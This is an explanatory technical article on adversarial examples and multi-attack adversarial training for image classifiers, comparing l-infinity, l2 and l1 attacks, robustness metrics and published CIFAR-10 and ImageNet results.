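# Learned noise generators and multi-attack adversarial training: robustness to several attack types, and its cost against single-attack training

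## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates such examples against the model during training and teaches it to classify them correctly. It works against the kind of change the developer chose but often fails against other kinds. Multi-attack adversarial training is meant to cover several kinds at once. Some versions add a noise generator, a small network that learns what noise to add to the training images.

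An image classifier takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, scaled from 0 to 1), returns a probability for every label in a fixed set, and predicts the label with the highest probability. The loss is a number that measures how wrong this output is, given the image's true label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is near zero when the model gives the true label almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

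An attacker can also use gradients to change an image, holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pixels so that the loss rises. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the resulting images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they studied, they found one that was hard to see. AlexNet classified a whole set of altered photographs, nearly identical to the originals, as "ostrich". A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but networks got none right under much fainter adversarial changes, so the size of the change did not explain the errors. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks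 trained on entirely different images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε × m × n. This increase grows with the number of values, even though each value moves by only ε, and even a tiny colour image has thousands of values. Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single step of this kind made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

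### Three ways to measure a change

A change to an image can be written as a list δ with one entry per pixel value, and a norm of δ measures how slight the change is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. Each choice of norm and budget ε defines an attack type, which is the set of all changes whose norm is at most ε. Some attack types are not defined by norms, such as small rotations of the image.

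An attacker's best strategy is quite different under each of the three norms. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small images with 3,072 values each, and *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives its usual attack budgets as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker does best to change them all. The result looks like faint noise over the whole picture.

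The ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes across all values. A budget of 12 allows a change of one brightness step in every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in twelve values. Attacks tend toward the second, strongly altering a few pixels and leaving most of the image untouched. An ℓ2 change falls between these extremes. Because the ℓ2 norm squares each change, large changes use up more of the budget, so the attacker spreads the change out but alters values more where the loss is more sensitive. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 comes to a little over two brightness steps per value.

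These families overlap little. An ℓ∞ change that alters every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. Moving a single value from 0 to 1 uses only a twelfth of the ℓ1 budget, but the change is more than thirty times the ℓ∞ limit.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding the exact worst change within a budget is infeasible for a real network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the attack to train and test against.

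1. Start from a random change δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels of the altered image.
3. Add to δ the step of size α that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it: replace it with the nearest change that does not. Keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 as well.
5. Go back to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds.

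The steepest step of size α depends on the norm used to measure it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) gives the step for three norms. For ℓ∞, it is α times the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by α. For ℓ2, it is the gradient rescaled to length α. For ℓ1, the whole step goes into the coordinate where the gradient is largest.

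The projection also depends on the norm. For ℓ∞, it clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it shrinks δ to length ε. For ℓ1, it reduces the absolute value of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, so that the absolute values sum to ε.

A three-pixel image can illustrate this. Its pixels are (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and the gradient is (6, −3, 2), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.06. The attack starts from δ = 0, with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.14 for all three norms. Real attacks use steps well below the budget, but this step exceeds it so that the perturbation has to be projected back.

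| Norm | Steepest step | After projection | New image | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.14, −0.14, 0.14) | (0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.10, 0.90) | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.12, −0.06, 0.04) | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | (0.586, 0.157, 0.829) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | (0.14, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0, 0) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.80) | 0.6 |

The last column gives the dot product of the gradient and the projected change. For the same numerical budget, ℓ∞ allows the largest changes and ℓ1 the smallest, which is why the usual budgets range from 8/255 for ℓ∞ to 12 for ℓ1.

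Suppose that in the second round the new gradient is largest in magnitude, and negative, at the second pixel. The step takes δ to (0.10, −0.14, 0), with a total size of 0.24. The ℓ1 projection then shrinks each of the two nonzero entries by 0.07, giving (0.03, −0.07, 0) and bringing the total back to 0.10. The attacker has moved most of the budget from the first pixel to the second.

Good ℓ1 attacks have been harder to build than good ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the one-coordinate step is very slow on a real image, since each round changes one value in thousands. Their version moves a group of the largest coordinates at once. Maini and colleagues similarly move 5 to 20 coordinates per step, and run 50 steps of size 1.0 within an ℓ1 budget of 12. Their ℓ∞ attack on the same images takes 40 steps of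 0.003 within a budget of 0.03.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

**minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

Here θ is the model's weights, x an image, y its true label, L the loss and S the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that most increases the loss for a given model and image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under those worst changes. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data.

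Danskin's theorem would justify the weight update if the loss were smooth and the attack found the true maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is fair evidence that PGD finds a loss about as high as a gradient-based search can, though they conceded that it does not rule out isolated higher maxima. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training.

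Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When the same group trained at the larger perturbation budgets with a single large gradient-sign step instead of PGD, the networks fitted that narrow set of examples and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every input.

Training on random noise protects a model much less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on the digit network that had misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training on adversarial examples cut that error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum, so the noisy images are almost never hard cases for the model. A defence that adds noise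 to training images therefore has to choose the noise with some care.

Adversarial training with PGD takes much more compute than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so T attack steps multiply the compute for each batch by T + 1, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the common ten-step recipe at nine times the compute of ordinary training. This is a little below the eleven times that the textbook's formula gives, probably because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. The seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues took about four days on one graphics card, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which proposes a faster scheme that uses each backward pass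 for both the attack and the weight update. Adversarial training does not increase the compute needed to run the finished model, but attacking every image in several ways during training multiplies the compute needed for the attacks.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack type, so the measured value depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack could lower it.

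Results have improved since, though with a loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% clean accuracy. The 98 RobustBench models in that category averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Part of the gap in clean accuracy arises because robust models often use older network designs. The average loss fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points when they were compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

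Perfect robust accuracy is probably unattainable at this perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that humans would no longer assign the original label to about a tenth of all attacked images. Their projections of robust accuracy for ever larger models and datasets level off at about the corresponding limit, near 90%.

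Most experiments in this field use four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has images of the same size, showing digits cropped from street photographs. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals at 64 by 64 pixels. It is drawn from ImageNet, which has more than a million full-size training photographs in 1,000 classes, so adversarial training on ImageNet takes much more computation.

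### The attacker's choice

The min-max problem covers only changes in the set S. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never changes a pixel value by more than that amount, but an attacker can use a different norm. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 92.0% on clean images, 71.0% under the ℓ∞ attack, and 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8. Its union accuracy, the share of images that withstood both kinds of attack, was also 16.4%, because an attacker who can use either kind will choose the one the model resists less.

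## Choosing the attacks, their budgets and the score

Before training a model to withstand several kinds of change, a developer has to choose the attack types, a budget for each, and a way to count success. The attack types and budgets make up the threat model, which is the set of all changes the attacker may use. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, define theirs as a union of three sets, which with their CIFAR-10 budgets is:

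**Δ = B₁(12) ∪ B₂(0.5) ∪ B∞(8/255)**

Each B is a norm ball, the set of all changes within the budget in brackets, and the attacker may use any change in at least one of the three balls. Δ replaces the single set S in the min-max problem of adversarial training.

### How the budgets overlap

If one norm ball contains another, the smaller one adds nothing to the threat model. Whether this happens depends on the budgets and on the number of values in an image. A change to a single value has the same size in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. If the attacker changes each of the d values by ε, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε, the ℓ2 norm is √d × ε and the ℓ1 norm is d × ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4.

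At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, this gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 or more would make the ℓ∞ budget redundant. An ℓ2 budget of 0.031 or less would be redundant, because no change within it could exceed the ℓ∞ limit. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between these bounds and allows one value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

The same reasoning gives a range for each pair of norms. Croce and Hein state the one for ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

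| Fixed budget | Other norm | Range in which neither ball contains the other | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2 | 0.031 to 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1 | 0.031 to 96.4 | 12 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1 | 0.5 to 27.7 | 12 |

The ℓ2 ball also contains changes that lie in neither of the other two. Suppose the attacker moves one value by slightly more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps and every other value by about one step. This just exceeds both the ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ1 budget of 12, but its Euclidean length is only about 0.22. No shorter change escapes both balls, so the ℓ2 budget adds changes with lengths between 0.22 and 0.5. (Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 alone may still protect against them, for reasons that a later section explains.)

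### Attack types outside the norms

Norms compare two images value by value, so they measure some changes poorly. Rotating a photograph slightly can greatly alter most of its pixel values, though a person sees the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. These rotations and shifts have so few parameters that the attacker can search them exhaustively, without gradients.

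Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built several other attacks for ImageNet-sized images:

- The elastic attack warps the image. Each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point, and the budget limits how far away that point can be.
- The JPEG attack converts the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, runs PGD on those with an ℓ∞ budget, and converts the result back.
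- The fog and snow attacks draw weather over the image. The attacker adjusts the parameters of a fog-drawing algorithm, or the intensity and direction of the snowflakes.
- The Gabor attack overlays a striped noise pattern and adjusts properties such as its orientation.

In all of these attacks, the attacker optimises the change against the model. Randomly drawn versions of the new attacks barely affected the classifiers, but the optimised snow caused confident errors despite being fainter than the random snow.

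Budgets for fog and warping have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues compared attack types by difficulty. They adversarially trained models on each attack at a range of sizes, then used the results to set the range for testing. The range started at the largest size that a model trained on the attack could withstand with almost no loss. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this meant an accuracy within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary model reaches on clean images. The range ended at the size where the trained model's accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people. For each attack, they picked six sizes in this range that matched the difficulty of six ℓ∞ budgets as closely as possible. A model's score against an attack is its total accuracy over the six sizes, as a percentage of the total achieved by training on that attack.

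*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) also scores models relative to training on the attack itself. It covers nine attack types, including colour shifts and small movements of pixels, each at 20 strengths. Among 16 published CIFAR-10 models, the best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76 out of a nominal 100, but no model scored above 3.30 on its own worst attack. A developer who adds every known attack type to the threat model is therefore setting a target that none of these models came close to meeting.

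### Union and average robust accuracy

Take N test images and n attack types. Let r(i, j) be 1 if the model classifies image j correctly under every change that attack type i allows, and 0 otherwise. The scores are then:

**robust accuracy under type i: A(i) = the mean of r(i, j) over all images j**

**average robust accuracy = [A(1) + … + A(n)] / n**

**union accuracy = the mean over all images j of the minimum of r(1, j), …, r(n, j)**

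The minimum is 1 only if the image withstands every attack type. As with a single attack type, measured scores are upper bounds.

Ten images are enough to show how far the two scores can differ.

| Attack type | Images still classified correctly | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| ℓ2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% |
| ℓ1 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |

The average robust accuracy is 60%. Only images 1, 2 and 3 appear in every row, so the union accuracy is 30%.

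The right score depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker picks one of the three types at random for each image. The model then classifies 60% of the images correctly on average. If the attacker has to use one type for all the images, the best choice is ℓ∞, which leaves 50% correct. An attacker who can choose a different type for each image leaves only 30% correct. Anyone with access to the model can run all three attacks on an image and keep whichever works, so union accuracy is the score that fits an attacker who chooses freely. Tramèr and Boneh likewise consider it the more natural measure for security. (An attacker who mixes types within one image may do better still.)

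The average is more useful when attackers don't adapt to the model. Dai and colleagues weight each attack type by how often attackers use it, if the developer knows this. The plain average assumes that all types are equally common. Their formula for worst-case error takes the highest error of any one attack type, which corresponds to the 50% in this example, not the 30%. "Worst-case accuracy" can mean either figure, so readers should check which one is meant.

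The average also depends on which attack types are in the set. Removing ℓ2, the easiest type in the example, lowers the average from 60% to 55% but leaves the union accuracy at 30%. Adding an easy type can raise the average for the same model, but adding a type of any difficulty cannot raise the union accuracy.

Average and union accuracy can favour different training methods. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, one method had a higher average than another (54.2% against 53.4%) but a lower union accuracy (40.4% against 44.0%). Both scores are usually well below single-norm accuracy. For ten models from RobustBench, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that the average across norms was 12.3 percentage points below the ℓ∞ accuracy, and the worst case was 23.5 points below.

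Evaluators cannot calculate union accuracy from a table of single-attack results. With the three accuracies in the example, it could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on which images the model classifies correctly under each attack. Evaluators therefore have to record the outcome for every image, as Maini and colleagues did, and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

### The ceiling without a trade-off

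A union accuracy of 44% is hard to judge without a reference point. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the model's own single-attack accuracies (*S2O*, 2026). Tramèr and Boneh used this limit to set a ceiling for multi-attack training, based on separate models each trained on one attack type. If a single model matched each of these specialists on the attack that specialist was trained on, its average accuracy would equal the mean of their accuracies. Its union accuracy would at best equal the lowest of them, and only if every image it classified correctly under the hardest attack was also classified correctly under the others.

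In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the ℓ∞ specialist reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ1 specialist 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. The ceiling was therefore 66.2% for the union and 68.6% for the average, and their best model trained on both attacks reached 61.1% and 64.1%. For the small network that Croce and Hein trained, the specialists reached 48.1% for ℓ∞, 68.7% for ℓ2 and 59.5% for ℓ1, so the ceiling is 48.1% for the union and 58.8% for the average. A union accuracy of 44.0% is about four points below that ceiling, so most of its distance from 100% comes from the difficulty of the ℓ∞ attack alone.

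This ceiling is an estimate, because a specialist may not be the best possible model for its attack. A larger network or more training data would raise the ceiling, so a fair comparison uses specialists with the same network architecture and training data as the multi-attack model.

The ceiling also makes the choice of budgets important. If one attack type is much harder than the rest, the union accuracy mostly measures resistance to that type. The hardest type is ℓ∞ at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, but it was ℓ1 in Croce and Hein's ImageNet experiments, which used a large ℓ1 budget of 255.

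### Comparing results across papers

Published budgets differ, sometimes by a lot.

| Source | Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | not used | 2000/255 (about 7.84) |
| Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| *S2O*, first setting | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| *S2O*, second setting | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |
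| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |

Recent papers also use different budgets for larger images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of 4/255, 3 and 40 for ImageNet. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses 4/255, 2 and 75 for a 100-class subset. The ℓ1 budget of 255 is more than six times the budget of 40 for images from the same dataset.

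These differences can easily outweigh the differences between training methods. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model, while Tramèr and Boneh got 71.0% with the same network design and kind of training but half the ℓ∞ budget. Tramèr and Boneh's union accuracy of 61.1% also does not show that their method is better than that of Maini and colleagues, who reached 47.0% against three attack types with larger budgets. The same caution applies to the models that Madaan, Shin and Hwang trained with a noise generator. Dai and colleagues list the ℓ1 budget for these models as 2000/255, about two-thirds of the now common 12.

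Even when two papers agree on a budget, the ranking of models at that budget may not hold at others. Scionis and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against budget for 20 CIFAR-10 models, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 budget varied. For example, a model trained on ℓ∞ alone had 71.1% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, against 58.9% for the three-norm model of Maini and colleagues, but the order reversed at larger ℓ2 budgets. Some budgets in such a sweep are far from any a developer would choose, so a change of rank there may not matter. A developer who is unsure how strong the attacker will be should still compare models over a range of budgets, using the same attacks for each.

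## What training on one attack gives against the others

Training on one attack type usually gives some protection against others, and a multi-attack method has to improve on this to justify its extra computation. Croce and Hein measured this protection on CIFAR-10 by training a large network, WideResNet-28-10, from scratch on one norm at a time, then attacking each model under all three norms at the usual budgets.

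| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 40.3% | 9.1% |
| ℓ2 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 47.6% | 31.3% |
| ℓ1 | 83.7% | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 52.5% | 30.7% |

These figures are averages over several runs, with standard deviations below one percentage point. An ordinary network has no robustness to the three attacks. A smaller one that Croce and Hein tested scored 94.4% on clean images and 0.0% under each attack.

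The three attacks differ in difficulty, so the table is best read down the columns. Every model resists ℓ2 attacks fairly well. Training on ℓ1 gives 65.1% accuracy against them, not far below the 70.9% from training on ℓ2. Training on ℓ2 also partly protects against the other two attacks. Training on ℓ∞ barely helps against ℓ1 attacks, giving 9.1% accuracy compared with 61.6% from ℓ1 training. ℓ1 training helps much more against ℓ∞ attacks, giving 30.7%, more than half of what ℓ∞ training achieves.

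So the single-attack baseline is 31.3% for union accuracy, from ℓ2 training, and 52.5% for average accuracy, from ℓ1 training. The ceiling without a trade-off, calculated from the three specialists as in the previous section, is 52.0% for the union and 61.5% for the average. Multi-attack training could therefore add up to about 21 points to union accuracy but only 9 to the average. A developer who cares only about average accuracy can get most of it by training on ℓ1 alone, which takes about as much compute per epoch as ℓ∞ training.

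The best single attack to train on can depend on the network. On the smaller PreAct ResNet-18, ℓ1 training gave the highest union accuracy (22.1%), followed by ℓ2 (20.9%) and ℓ∞ (6.3%).

Comparing a multi-attack method only with ℓ∞ training overstates its benefit. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, the best multi-attack model beat the ℓ∞-trained model by almost 45 points of union accuracy. But it was only 8 points ahead of the best single-attack model, which was trained on ℓ1 attacks and had 53.1% union accuracy.

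### Why ℓ2 lies between the other two

A linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of a weighted total of the input values, gives a rough explanation. The most that an attacker with budget ε can shift this total depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ∞, it is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under ℓ2, it is ε times the Euclidean length of the list of weights.
- Under ℓ1, it is ε times the largest absolute weight.

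A classifier can put a weight of 1 on a single value or a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 values. The absolute weights sum to 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the spread-out classifier is ten times as exposed to ℓ∞ changes. It is only a tenth as exposed to ℓ1 changes, because its largest weight is 0.1 instead of 1. Both sets of weights have a Euclidean length of 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can shift either classifier's output equally far.

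Training against ℓ∞ thus favours relying on a few input values, training against ℓ1 favours spreading the weight over many, and training against ℓ2 favours neither. Deep networks are not linear, so this reasoning supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### Public models and larger images

Croce and Hein also tested robust models that other groups had published. The largest CIFAR-10 models in this table, the WideResNet-70-16s, also used extra training images.

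| Dataset | Network | Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 88.7% | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 91.5% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 27.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | perceptual | 82.6% | 31.1% | 62.4% | 33.6% | 27.7% |
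| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% | 13.5% |

Progress against ℓ∞ attacks has carried over poorly to ℓ1 attacks. The larger ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model beats the smaller one by 14.7 points under ℓ∞ but by only 3.1 points under ℓ1. The five public ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested had accuracies between 5.0% and 10.8% under ℓ1. The standard leaderboards show little of this gap because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, they do not cover attacks that concentrate on a few pixels.

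The perceptual model comes from perceptual adversarial training, which uses another neural network, instead of any of the three norms, to limit how different the altered image looks. It has the highest union accuracy of the three CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s but also the lowest clean accuracy. Training on a single well-chosen attack type can evidently protect a model fairly evenly against all three norms.

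On ImageNet, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 withstood no ℓ1 attacks. This is partly because the ℓ1 budget of 255 is large, but the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 still kept 14.0% accuracy under the same attack. Transfer also depends on the network design. After training on ℓ∞, the ResNet-50 reached 17.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, while XCiT-S, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 45.3%. XCiT-S also had little resistance to ℓ1 attacks.

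### Transfer to warped and compressed images

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one attack type up to a chosen maximum size. They then tested every model against 32 attacks, which covered three norm-based types (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1) and two others (JPEG and elastic warping) at six or seven sizes each.

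Training on elastic attacks, which warp the image, transferred worst. Models trained on strong warping got better at resisting it but lost accuracy against all four other attack types. Testing at a single size would have missed this loss, which appears only as the size used in training grows. The choice of sizes can also mislead, since ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results when the group deliberately used ranges of unequal difficulty.

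They also found that ℓ2 training was slightly worse than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks and better against everything else. This held at every size for which ℓ∞ training was useful, and they took it as some evidence that ℓ2 is the better attack to train on. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 16 points.

The budgets probably explain much of the difference. Each of these larger images has 150,528 values, so changing every value by one brightness step gives a Euclidean length of about 388 steps. Kang and colleagues compared an ℓ2 budget of 300 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 step, then doubled both repeatedly, so their ℓ2 budget was always about 77% of the length of the largest ℓ∞ change. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only 29% of the corresponding length. An ℓ2 attack with a larger relative budget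 can make changes much more like those of an ℓ∞ attack, so training on it should protect better against ℓ∞ attacks.

Two features of this experiment make the models look more robust than they are. The attacker had to push each image into one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The ℓ1 attack was also weak. Tramèr and Boneh found that their own ℓ1 attack raised the loss of an undefended model much further. The comparisons between training methods are more trustworthy than the accuracies, at least outside the ℓ1 results.

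### A task with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether robustness transfers poorly between attack types because of flaws in current training methods or because some attack types conflict. They proved that no classifier can do well against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on an artificial task that earlier researchers had introduced to study the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

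Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent normal variables with mean η × y and standard deviation 1.

With 100 weak features and η = 0.2, each weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. But the sum of all 100 has mean 20y and standard deviation 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well with either kind of feature.

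In Theorem 1, the ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 2η, which is 0.4 here, and the ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 2. Every classifier then has an average error of at least one half over the two attack types.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under ℓ∞ | Error under ℓ1 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 3.6% | 50.7% |
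| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The strong feature is safe from the ℓ∞ attacker, who can move it only from 1 to 0.6, but the ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget of 2 to move it from 1 to −1. The weak features are vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker, who can move all 100 of them by 0.4 and so shift the mean of their sum from 20 to −20. The ℓ1 attacker can shift that mean only from 20 to 18.

It might seem that a classifier could combine both kinds of feature to escape the trade-off. The proof rules this out by considering one particular attack of each type:

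1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 0.4y from every weak feature. The weak features now follow the distribution of the opposite label, while the strong feature is unchanged.
2. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, so the strong feature now follows the distribution of the opposite label, while the weak features are unchanged.
3. Take an example with label +1 after the ℓ∞ attack. Its strong feature looks like +1 and its weak features look like −1.
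4. Take an example with label −1 after the ℓ1 attack. Its strong feature also looks like +1 and its weak features look like −1.

These two kinds of attacked example have exactly the same distribution, but their true labels differ. Whatever a classifier answers, it gains accuracy under one attack and loses the same amount under the other. In symbols, let p be the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature looks positive and the weak ones negative, and q the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then:

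**accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = (1 + p − q) / 2**

**accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = (1 + q − p) / 2**

The two accuracies always sum to 1, so the average error is exactly one half. A better attacker can only raise it. Flipping x₀ every time corrects the 5% of examples in which x₀ was already wrong. An attacker who leaves those examples alone makes the strong-feature classifier fail on every example, so the table shows 100% rather than 95%.

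Tramèr and Boneh call two attack types mutually exclusive when no classifier's average error against the two can be better than chance. Their argument extends to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. ℓ2 pairs with itself, which fits its position in the middle of the measured results.

### Rotations and ℓ∞ changes

Theorem 2 gives a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. The features now lie on a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. For technical reasons, the strong feature is also normally distributed around y. Every classifier then has an average error of at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), a bound that approaches 1/2 as N grows.

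A classifier can resist the rotations by ignoring every position the strong feature could reach, but it then relies entirely on weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists ℓ∞ changes, but a rotation can hide that feature among the weak ones.

Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, which give 49 positions. With at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% against ℓ∞ changes and another does against shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

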